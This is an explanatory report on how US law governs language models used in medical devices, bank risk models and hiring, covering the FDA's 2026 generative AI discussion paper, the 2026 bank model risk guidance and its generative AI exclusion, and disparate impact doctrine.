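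Device law binds UpDoc on all four counts. The app is clearly a device, and its manufacturer carries the duties. Anyone with the doctor's plan and the readings can check whether a dose is correct. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside its change control plan without filing with the FDA, the product is "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, and the agency can go to court to stop its sale. None of this places a duty on the developer of the language model. Instead, the manufacturer has designed the app so that the model has few opportunities to cause harm.

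The language model can still affect the dose. If a patient says "one-eighteen" and the model records 180, the algorithm will correctly calculate a dose from the wrong reading, and may raise the insulin of someone who needs no more. The cap on dose changes limits the harm. The FDA's decision summary calls the conversational part of the product a "Conversation Service", gives no error rate for it, and doesn't mention a language model. The clearance is therefore weak evidence about how the FDA would test a language model, but much better evidence that a vendor can avoid most of that question by limiting the model to conversation.

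### When the model makes the decision

If a competitor let the model choose the insulin dose after talking to the patient, instead of using a fixed algorithm, UpDoc would be a poor predicate for its device. The intended use might be the same, but the model would raise safety questions that a calculator does not, such as whether it would recommend the same dose twice given the same information. UpDoc's own manufacturer could not make this change under its change plan either, because the plan requires deterministic dosing.

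The competitor would probably need De Novo classification or, if the FDA put the product in class III, premarket approval. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain these clearances, is fairly optimistic in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that AI agents can obtain clearance if their function is bounded and a clinician supervises them. But De Novo classification also requires evidence that the product is safe, so the competitor would still have to find a way to test it.

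The heart-attack application has no doctor's plan to limit what it does. Its vendor could imitate UpDoc by having the model ask a standard set of questions and using a fixed scoring rule to make the decision. This would be much easier to test, but it would lose much of the benefit of a language model, which can use details the patient mentions that no questionnaire asks about.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

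Device makers and clinicians have disagreed about whether the existing rules are adequate for such products. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported in January 2025 that AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, considered the FDA's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. The American Hospital Association later sided broadly with the radiologists, telling the FDA that existing frameworks do not yet fully account for bias, hallucinations and model drift (a change in performance over time) (AHA, 2025).

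The FDA's most detailed response so far is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions published on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz 2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm judges that the FDA's ideas for testing before sale fit within existing processes, but that its ideas for monitoring after sale may need new powers.

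The paper keeps evaluation focused on the finished product. Under the approach the FDA is considering, a manufacturer would test the device as patients or doctors will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". The manufacturer would have to test its own prompts, safeguards and interface even if the model scored well, and the model's developer would not have to prove anything about the model.

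The FDA proposes to place each function on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from only giving information, to directing people towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. In the paper's examples, as reported by Innolitics, advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high, even though both are only information. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower than software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

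The amount of evidence required would depend on a product's place on the grid, whether or not the product contains a language model. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin also sits high on the grid, yet the FDA cleared UpDoc, which gives such advice, without a clinical trial. The grid might therefore require more evidence for a product like UpDoc than the 510(k) did. It is hard to tell because, as Covington points out, the paper does not link the grid to the three device classes or specify which tests apply in each region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce worries that the grid will become a new classification system in practice. It argues that if requirements jump at each line, manufacturers will design products around the lines instead of the risks.

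### A licensing exam for software

The FDA bases its testing proposal on how the medical profession assesses doctors. Examiners don't test medical students on every case a doctor might see, and DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA as saying that testing every conceivable input to a device "may be unreasonable" too. The alternative is to test a range of competences and infer that the device can handle similar cases.

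The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the finished device through many standard tests without involving real patients. The paper lists ten elements to choose from, depending on the product. They include clinical knowledge, asking the right follow-up questions, handling quantities and units, performing equally well for different groups of patients, and staying within scope when a user tries to get the device to go beyond it. Manufacturers would set the tests, scoring rules and pass marks beforehand, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

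For the heart-attack application, a test might simulate a patient who complains of indigestion and doesn't mention a numb left arm until the eighth message. The evaluator would measure how quickly the application then recommends an ambulance. The application would lose marks for reassuring the patient too readily or for sending everyone with indigestion to hospital. Refusing too often also counts as a failure, so a vendor could not pass by making the application useless.

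The second stage is clinical confirmation. In its lighter forms, the manufacturer tests the device on real patients' records, or in "shadow" mode, where it runs alongside a clinic's work but nobody there sees its answers. The manufacturer can also hire actors to play patients or ask clinicians to judge how the device handles real cases. The most demanding form is a prospective study, which follows patients while they use the device. The FDA does not expect one for every product.

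### Objections to benchmark-based evaluation

The FDA lists some weaknesses of public benchmarks. The questions can end up in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memorization. Scores can become so high that the test no longer separates good products from better ones, and the questions may not resemble what patients ask. An independent body could reduce the first two problems by keeping its questions secret and replacing them regularly. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency is considering such a role for third parties. To address the third problem, someone would still have to study how patients describe their symptoms, such as how frightened people describe chest pain, and write questions to match.

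Rare failures are harder to test for. If a device makes no dangerous mistakes in 3,000 independent test cases, its true rate of such mistakes is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That conclusion holds only for patients like those in the test. To show the same for older women, people with diabetes and people writing in their second language, the vendor would need around 3,000 cases for each group. Automated grading makes this affordable, and the paper allows a language model to grade the answers if it is independent of both the vendor and the developer. However, two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so clinicians would still need to check a sample of the grades.

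The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it implies a general, human-like ability. The objection has some force, because a language model's abilities may be less even than a person's. An examiner can assume that a doctor who understands rare drug interactions can also convert pounds to kilograms, but may not be able to assume the same of a model. The Chamber would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The FDA's proposal is close to this, since the agency would choose the elements of competency to suit the intended use and treats calculation as a separate element.

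Lenz raises the more basic problem of how to set the pass mark. Manufacturers normally derive acceptance criteria from a product's design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for software whose output varies. It mainly suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". This gives the vendor a benchmark, but the median cardiologist and the median family doctor would set different standards for chest pain. There is also a reasonable case for holding a widely used application to a higher standard than the median clinician, because it can make the same mistake everywhere at once, while a doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients.

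Finally, a good answer in a test may not lead to a good decision by a patient. The FDA proposes clinical confirmation because it accepts that benchmarks may not predict performance in clinical use. But a shadow trial, in which patients never see the software's answers, cannot show how they would respond to them, and actors may not respond as patients in pain would. For an application that tells people whether to call an ambulance, a prospective study seems necessary.

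### Monitoring after sale

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift.

Innolitics, which has argued for this exchange since 2024, points out that a study before launch measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It also openly likes that vendors would spend less before they earn revenue. But patients bear the additional risk in the meantime, and monitoring works only if somebody learns what happened to them. For example, a reviewer can see that the application called a pain muscular but may never find out that it was a heart attack.

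The FDA may also be less willing to make this exchange than the paper suggests. Lenz recalls that the agency has previously offered to let data collected after sale fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. In comments on an earlier FDA request about AI performance, AdvaMed opposed new monitoring requirements for all devices and argued that the existing quality rules were robust enough, MedTech Dive reported.

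### The developer updates the model overnight

Suppose the FDA has authorised the heart-attack application, which sends each patient's messages to a general-purpose model on the model developer's servers. The application's vendor changes nothing, but the developer replaces the model with a newer version. The new version is better at most things, though slightly more likely to reassure people.

The vendor is responsible for noticing when the model is updated, because it is the manufacturer of the device. The FDA's quality regulation does not apply to companies that make only components. It requires device manufacturers to control what they buy. A developer that sells general access to its model may not know that a medical device depends on it. Unless the vendor has negotiated advance notice, it has to detect the update from the model's answers.

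One method, which Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024, is to repeat a performance test every night. Suppose a vendor runs 500 new test conversations each night and the application normally gets 1% of them wrong, or about five. An update that doubled the error rate would raise that to about ten. An alarm set at ten errors would go off by chance about once a month without an update, and after the update it would miss the doubled error rate on nearly half of all nights. The vendor would probably catch the problem within two or three nights, after some patients had received the worse advice. If the update affected only people who describe jaw pain, catching it might take far longer.

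The vendor must then retest the application and decide whether the change could significantly affect safety. If so, the law requires a new submission, which is meant to come before the change, but here the changed device is already in use. A change plan would help if it covered new versions of the model. The vendor could specify in advance which tests a new version must pass, but could hardly predict what the developer will alter. The FDA asks in its paper how to handle such changes, and has not settled whether a vendor could simply document them or would need authorisation first.

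Innolitics advises vendors to negotiate "version pinning", under which the developer keeps serving the same version until the vendor has tested the next one. This is the most practical option available now, though developers eventually retire old versions. UpDoc's design offers a different protection, because an update to its language model might garble more readings but would leave the dosing algorithm unchanged.

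The vendor also has to report to the FDA if it learns that the application may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It can do this from its own records and complaints, as long as somebody connects the injury with the application. It is harder for the vendor to explain why the model changed, because it sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The FDA sees no more than that unless the developer cooperates.

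To obtain that cooperation, the FDA suggests a "Foundation Model Device Master File". A developer would voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model and, with the developer's permission, vendors could refer to the file in their own submissions. The FDA would like the file to cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, and commitments to notify others of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that vendors would still have to prove that their own devices are safe.

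A master file would mainly help the FDA's reviewers, since a vendor can refer to one without reading it. For the overnight update, the useful part is the developer's commitment to give notice, which could also be made in a contract. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics hopes that they will compete for medical customers by publishing more, which is plausible for developers that want hospital business. But the proposal would impose no duty on a developer that declined.

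The discussion paper had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The groups are surely right that a doctor is poorly placed to detect an overnight update. In this example, though, two companies made the tool, and the FDA does not already regulate the one that changed the model.

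Reuter reported in November that the FDA plans to develop a policy, but the agency has not yet published a draft. Covington thinks this could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only several years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions, as it did with the first change plans. It may do so again here, because a De Novo decision on a product whose model makes the medical judgement would create a predicate for its competitors.

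## Whether bank model risk rules cover language models

Bank supervisors in the United States deal with banks, much as the FDA deals with device manufacturers, and have little direct contact with the developers of the AI that banks use. Their guidance on predictive software concerns model risk management, in which a bank inventories its models, validates them and monitors them in use. "Model" here has an older, technical meaning that covers the formula behind a credit score and the simulation behind a stress test, but not necessarily a general-purpose AI model.

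The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued this advice jointly in April 2011, in a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its handbook booklet on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

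### Two definitions of "model"

A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), reproduces the 2011 definition, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* contains the new one. The two definitions differ as follows.

| Clause | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "quantitative method, system, or approach" | "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" |
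| What it applies | "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" | "statistical, economic, or financial theories" |
| What goes in | "input data", expressly including qualitative information and expert judgement | "input data", with no mention of qualitative information |
| What comes out | "quantitative estimates" | "quantitative estimates" |
| Exclusions | None | Simple arithmetic; rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it; generative and agentic AI |

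The agencies do not explain how complex a method has to be, but the exclusions rule out a loan calculator in a spreadsheet and software that simply rejects every applicant under 18. Sullivan & Cromwell think the agencies wanted to reduce the number of systems that banks treat as models.

The new wording about complexity and theories would not exclude language models, which are complex and trained by a statistical method. For most uses of language models, coverage depends mainly on the clause about output, which the agencies did not change. Under either definition, a bank that uses a language model to summarise complaints or translate letters is not using a "model", because the output is not a quantitative estimate.

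The agencies expect the new guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. Previously, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had no asset threshold, and the FDIC's was $1 billion.

### The exclusion in footnote 3

Footnote 3 to the 2026 definition excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance defines neither term, but generative AI usually means AI that produces new content, such as text or images, and agentic AI means AI that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a fraud detector that only flags suspicious payments, remain in scope.

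Banks still have to control the excluded tools. Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The bank decides how much testing a language model needs, who approves it and when a person must check its work. Two banks could use the same language model for the same loans with very different controls without departing from the guidance.

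Even for models in scope, the agencies say in the guidance that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 version was not binding either, but Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it tied various provisions to "supervisory expectations", so banks could not be sure how examiners would treat a departure from it. The agencies have also dropped the 2011 version's call for a review of each model at least once a year.

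Footnote 3 therefore excludes language models from guidance that is not binding. The main practical effect is that there is no common standard for them. Under the OCC's rule on guidance, examiners may still cite guidance to give examples of safe and sound conduct, so an examiner can show a bank the 2026 text when asking why nobody validated its credit scorecard, the points system it uses to rate borrowers. The three agencies have no equivalent text for language models.

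### A language model that estimates default

Suppose a bank gives a language model the file on a small business that wants to borrow $200,000. The file contains tax returns, bank statements, a business plan and emails from the owner. The model returns one figure, a 4% probability that the business will default within two years.

The output fits the definition because a default probability is one of the most typical quantitative estimates in banking. A scorecard that calculated the same 4% from ten numbers would be in scope. But the language model is generative, so footnote 3 excludes it. The footnote should prevail over the general definition because it is more specific, and because it would have little purpose if it excluded only things the definition already left out.

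The answer is less clear when the bank changes how it builds the tool. It has at least three options:

1. It can ask a chatbot to write the probability as text. The chatbot is generative, so the guidance does not cover it.
2. It can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and replace the part that writes text with a part that outputs a single number. The bank then trains the result on its past loans. The finished tool generates no text, although nearly all of it comes from a generative model.
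3. It can have a language model extract income, debts and late payments from the file, and pass these figures to an ordinary scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model.

The guidance may or may not cover the second option, depending on whether "generative" describes what a tool does or where it came from. A cautious bank would treat it as covered, since the bank can test the output like any other default probability. In the third option, the guidance still indirectly affects the language model to some extent, because sound testing of a scorecard includes checking the quality of its inputs. This design resembles UpDoc, the insulin app.

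The credit memo tool is an easier case. It writes a few pages of prose for a loan officer, so it would not have been a "model" even under the 2011 definition, unless the bank also had it assign a risk grade. Including a ratio of the firm's income to its debt payments would not make it a model under the 2026 definition, because calculating the ratio is simple arithmetic.

A memo that omits a lawsuit mentioned on page 80 of the file can still do as much damage as a bad probability estimate, because the loan officer may approve a loan that the full file would have ruled out. Neither version of the guidance would apply to this error, since neither covers software that produces only words.

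### What can still bind a bank

In another footnote to the guidance, the agencies keep the power to act on violations of law and on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. This power comes from statute and does not depend on the kind of software the bank uses.

Congress never defined an unsafe or unsound practice. The OCC and the FDIC did so in a regulation that took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (2026). As the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains, a bank's conduct must now meet two conditions:

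1. It is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
2. It has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, is likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

An agency that finds such a practice can order the bank to stop. In some cases it can impose daily fines, and the FDIC can end the bank's deposit insurance.

It may be hard to show that a bank's use of a language model meets the first condition. Some commenters asked the OCC and FDIC to clarify what prudent operation means for novel activities. In the final rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the agencies declined to write a list and left the matter to examiners' judgement. Examiners can draw on decades of practice for scorecards, but language models have a much shorter track record, so a bank has more room to argue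 that it broke no accepted standard.

The second condition concerns financial harm, which means losses or other damage to the bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Suppose a bank lends $2 billion to small businesses because the language model estimates that 2% will default, and the true rate is 5%. If the bank loses 60 cents on each defaulted dollar, it expects to lose $24 million but will lose $60 million. The extra $36 million would probably be material for a bank with $200 million in capital. Whether it would be material for a bank with $5 billion in capital is less obvious, although the agencies will apply a lower threshold to riskier institutions and may assess a single business line.

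Harm must also be "likely". The agencies gave no percentage, but the probability has to be more than speculative. Some commenters objected that this would stop supervisors from addressing low-probability, high-impact risks. A language model that usually reads loan files well but occasionally fails badly across a whole class of borrowers could be such a risk.

This definition excludes harm to applicants. If the language model wrongly rejects 500 sound businesses, the bank loses some profit, but most of the harm falls on the business owners. To act, supervisors would then need a violation of law, such as credit discrimination.

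A "matter requiring attention" ranks below formal enforcement and is a finding that the bank must correct and present to its board. An examiner can issue one if imprudent conduct could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm, which is a lower bar than "likely", or if the bank has actually violated a banking law, with no test of financial harm. Crowell & Moring report that the agencies intend to issue them for violations only when those are "substantive", for example when they are systemic or have more than a minimal effect on customers. The OCC (2026) announced a proposal in August to put this distinction between substantive and technical violations into a regulation.

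Anything less serious becomes a "supervisory observation", which requires no plan of action. A bank that never validated its language model would probably receive only an observation if no harm was expected. But observations can have consequences because, as Crowell & Moring point out, examiners keep full discretion over a bank's ratings, including the rating of its management. A poor management rating can restrict what the bank's parent company may do. This seems the most realistic source of pressure on a bank that uses a language model carelessly but has not yet lost much money.

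The Federal Reserve did not join the regulation, though it has adopted similar standards through guidance. State supervisors can make formal findings as before. Individual directors and officers remain subject to an older case-law standard, under which an abnormal risk of loss is enough.

### Validating a model that the vendor can change

A bank could voluntarily apply the 2026 guidance to the language model that estimates default. The bank would examine the model's conceptual soundness, compare its estimates with outcomes, monitor it in use and subject it to what the agencies call "effective challenge". Each step is fairly easy for a scorecard but much harder for a closed model that a developer runs on its own servers and updates frequently.

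Validators test conceptual soundness by assessing how the developer designed and built a model, including the choice of data and assumptions. A scorecard might assign points to each of ten inputs. A validator can check that more debt means a worse score, and that the past loans used to set the points include some from a recession. With a closed language model, the bank usually has neither the parameters nor the training data. It can ask the model to explain the 4%, but a plausible explanation does not prove that the stated reasons produced the number.

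The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that theory is not always the best thing to examine, and mention interpretability measures and comparisons with other models as alternatives. The bank could double the debts in a loan file, leave everything else unchanged and check that the estimated probability of default rises. It could also rearrange the pages and check that the estimate stays the same. These tests are useful, but they cover only chosen files and reveal little about how the model will treat an unusual one.

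Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what later happened. If a scorecard gave 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default within two years, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. Anything from 12 to 28 could easily occur by chance, so the bank would miss a true default rate of 3% about four times in ten. To catch smaller errors, it needs more loans, which it can usually get by running the scorecard on old files whose outcomes it already knows.

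Old loan files are a poor test of a language model because its training data may include later news about the borrowers, or at least about their industries. For example, a model that estimates the risk of a 2019 loan to a restaurant may have been trained on reports that a pandemic closed restaurants in 2020. A fair test needs loans made after the training data ends, but the bank must then wait two years for the defaults. If the developer replaces the model twice a year, the tested model will be four versions old by the time the bank has results.

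The credit memo can't be compared with a single outcome, so reviewers could check a sample of memos against the loan files and count the errors and omissions. This would take more human time per case than checking a default rate, but the bank would get the results in days.

Ongoing monitoring is meant to catch changes after a model enters use. A scorecard stays fixed, so the bank watches for new kinds of applicants and rising defaults. A language model's developer may also change the model itself. The bank can rerun a fixed set of loan files after each update, much like the vendor of the heart-attack application in the previous section. But an evaluator of that application can know the right answer to a test conversation immediately. If an update moves a borrower's estimated chance of default from 4% to 6%, the bank can see that the model has changed but not which estimate is better.

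Version pinning would help here too, but an open-weight model on the bank's own computers would help more, because nobody else could change it. The bank would still not know what data the developer used, and it would have to compare the open model's accuracy with the closed model's.

Effective challenge means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed. When a bank builds its own scorecard, its validators can tell the developers to rebuild it, but they cannot order an AI company to retrain a model that it sells to thousands of other customers. They can influence only what the bank controls, by restricting the tool to small loans, adjusting its estimates upwards or ending its use. These powers are substantial if management is willing to accept the expense.

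The agencies now ask for less evidence about vendors' products than they used to. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the 2011 guidance told banks to get evidence from vendors about how they developed their models and to keep contingency plans in case a vendor failed. The 2026 version acknowledges that code, data and methods may be proprietary, and does not expressly require contingency plans. It still recommends that banks understand a vendor model's design and data, which they can hardly do if the developer keeps both secret.

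### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its own examiners. The US administration has used "Super Intelligence", or SI, as its name for all AI since September, so the framework is about the ordinary tools that banks already use. According to the framework, the April guidance applies to non-generative and non-agentic SI, which makes the new document more relevant to generative and agentic SI.

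The framework has 16 components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars:

- Purpose covers what the system may do.
- Risk covers what would happen if its output or action were wrong.
- Control covers the measures that prevent improper actions, including human approval and data protection.
- Oversight covers who monitors the system and who is accountable for it.
- Resilience covers how the bank would contain a failure and keep operating.
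- Assurance covers the evidence that the controls work, such as testing and audits.

For the language model that estimates default, an examiner might ask under "purpose" whether the bank approved it only for small business loans, and under "resilience" how the bank would keep lending if the developer withdrew it. The OCC also brings back some of the April guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework treats some model risk principles as "instructive" for SI but lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks. Reasons to adapt the checks include answers that vary and reliance on models that a third party continuously updates.

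The framework also contains an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank may base the classification on the potential consequences, how much agency it has given the system and how closely people supervise it, but not on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

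Under this approach, the bank should probably treat the credit memo as less risky than automatically approving loans based on the 4% estimate. But the bank would be wrong to infer from the OCC's example that every drafting tool is low-risk. A loan officer who reads 40 memos a day and rarely opens the underlying files is in practice leaving much of the decision to the language model. The framework distinguishes approving each action beforehand from actively monitoring with the practical ability to intervene, and an examiner could reasonably ask whether this officer is doing either.

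Classifying risk by consequences is better than the approach in footnote 3, because it brings the two loan tools into the same analysis whatever their output looks like. However, the framework imposes no duty on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks even to use it to assess themselves, and that it sets no enforceable standard. Banks also do not have to define a separate appetite for SI risk. Morrison Foerster nevertheless regard the framework as a useful indication of what examiners may consider. A prudent bank will presumably prepare answers to the questions its examiner already has.

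### State examiners and questions to banks

State supervisors had published their own version in September. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group compiled questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. This could matter most for smaller banks, because many fall below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance and many have state charters. A state examiner may therefore question them more closely about a language model than a federal one would.

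Examiners were asking banks about AI before either document existed. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), relaying a Reuters report of 12 June, described regulators raising the subject during routine examinations. By October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Supervisors can learn a good deal this way without any new rule, because banks are used to answering their questions. But bank examinations are confidential, so outsiders will struggle to judge what standard the examiners apply.

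The formal process has been slower. In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. There was no sign of it by early December.

### Whether bank law can reach the developer

Bank supervisors expect a bank to manage its relationships with the companies it relies on. Interagency guidance from 2023 covers every stage of these relationships, which the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) lists as planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. A bank following this guidance might ask the developer for notice of updates, test results and access to earlier versions of the model. If the developer refuses, the bank can only accept the risk or look elsewhere. A very large bank may bring enough business to persuade the developer to agree, but a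 community bank will probably have to take the standard contract.

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 gives the agencies more direct powers. When another company performs certain services for a bank, the agencies may regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The services include clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions. Estimating default probabilities seems statistical, and the developer of a closed model does this work on its own servers each time the bank sends a file. One can therefore reasonably argue that the Act lets examiners inspect how the developer performs the service.

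The argument is weaker if the bank buys a lending application from a vendor that sends the files to a developer, because the bank may have no contract with the developer. It fails if the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself, because the developer then performs no service. Even where the Act applies, it mainly gives examiners access to the developer. They can treat the developer's work as if the bank had done it, but the agencies have no binding standard for language models that banks build themselves.

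Supervisors could also reach developers through the statute's category of "institution-affiliated parties", which can include an independent contractor that knowingly or recklessly takes part in a violation of law or an unsafe practice likely to cause the bank more than a minimal loss. The narrower definition that the OCC and FDIC adopted in August does not protect such parties. But it would be hard to describe a developer as knowing or reckless if it sells general access to its model and does not know how the bank uses it. Supervisors could more plausibly use this provision against a developer that helped design the lending tool and concealed its errors.

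The European Union regulates banks' and other financial firms' dependence on technology companies more systematically, through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and include certain terms in them. European supervisors can also designate a technology provider as critical, based on how many important firms rely on it, for which functions, and how easily they could replace it.

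A lead supervisor can then inspect a critical provider and demand information from it. If the provider refuses, the supervisor can impose a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. The supervisor can also issue recommendations. The provider may decline to follow them if it explains why, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. DORA can therefore directly require a technology company to cooperate, and it puts considerable pressure on the company to fix problems.

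The first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many banks use language models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervisors could designate a model developer later if enough banks came to depend on it. DORA, however, covers the security and continuity of technology, so it does little about a language model that is always available but estimates a 2% risk of default for borrowers whose true risk is 5%.

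### Sensible restraint or a gap

Supporters of the exclusion argue that detailed rules for generative AI would soon be out of date. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes the exclusion to the speed of change, not necessarily to a belief that these tools need no governance. It also contrasts the old guidance, which addressed the danger of using bad models, with the new guidance, which recognises the danger of not using models. The supporters' argument has some merit. If the agencies had told banks in 2011 to document every assumption behind a language model, the banks would probably have produced long reports that explained very little. Harker (2026) adds in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to ensure these systems operate safely.

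Critics say the new guidance has a gap where banks most need help. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name, without making a phone call, the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026), published just before the guidance, described banks as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose systems. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

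The industry's position also weakens the case for a complete exclusion. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association wanted the agencies to clarify the old guidance, but still considered it an effective foundation for managing model risk as banks adopted AI.

Restraint makes more sense for methods than for principles. Nobody yet knows the best way to examine the conceptual soundness of a closed language model, so a fixed procedure could easily be wrong. But comparing predicted defaults with actual defaults is sensible whatever produced the prediction. Because of the exclusion, a bank that replaces its scorecard with a language model also moves from a tool covered by written guidance to one that it understands less and that no interagency guidance covers. That is a strange signal for supervisors to send, although it is unlikely to be a bank's reason for switching, since neither document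 is enforceable.

British guidance defines a model more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, set out its model risk principles in a 2023 statement, SS1/23, in force since May 2024. Its definition closely follows the American one from 2011, but it allows the output to be "quantitative or qualitative" and does not exclude generative AI. Both the default probability and the credit memo can therefore count as model outputs, and the bank decides how much scrutiny each one needs. The statement sets supervisory expectations, not law, and applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital.

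For American banks, the regulation on unsafe or unsound practices probably matters more than footnote 3. Even if the agencies restored language models to the guidance, an examiner who found an untested one could require the bank to act only if there were a violation of law or a reasonable expectation of material financial harm. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

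## Proving discrimination when a general-purpose model ranks people

The rules on unsafe banking protect banks from losses but do little for applicants whom a model wrongly turns away. Anti-discrimination law is meant to protect them. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability, or provide similar protection in housing and credit. An employer that uses a language model to rank 1,000 job applications can break these laws without meaning to.

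### Treatment, impact and the three steps of a claim

Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, for example by throwing away applications from women. Proving it usually requires proving a motive. Disparate impact requires no proof of motive, because it concerns neutral practices that have an unequal effect.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for all but its lowest tier of jobs. Black applicants met these requirements much less often than white applicants, after decades of discrimination in the state's schools, and nothing showed that the requirements predicted job performance. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, notes that the company introduced the tests on the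 day Title VII took effect. But the Court did not rely on a finding of bad intent.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

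None of these steps is specific to a technology. Courts have applied them to diplomas, written tests and minimum heights, and using a model to rank applications is a practice in the same sense. Nobody has to show what the developer intended the model for, or whether its output is a quantitative estimate. This law therefore covers general-purpose models more easily than device law or bank guidance does, and it places the duty on the employer. Measurement is a harder problem than whether the law applies.

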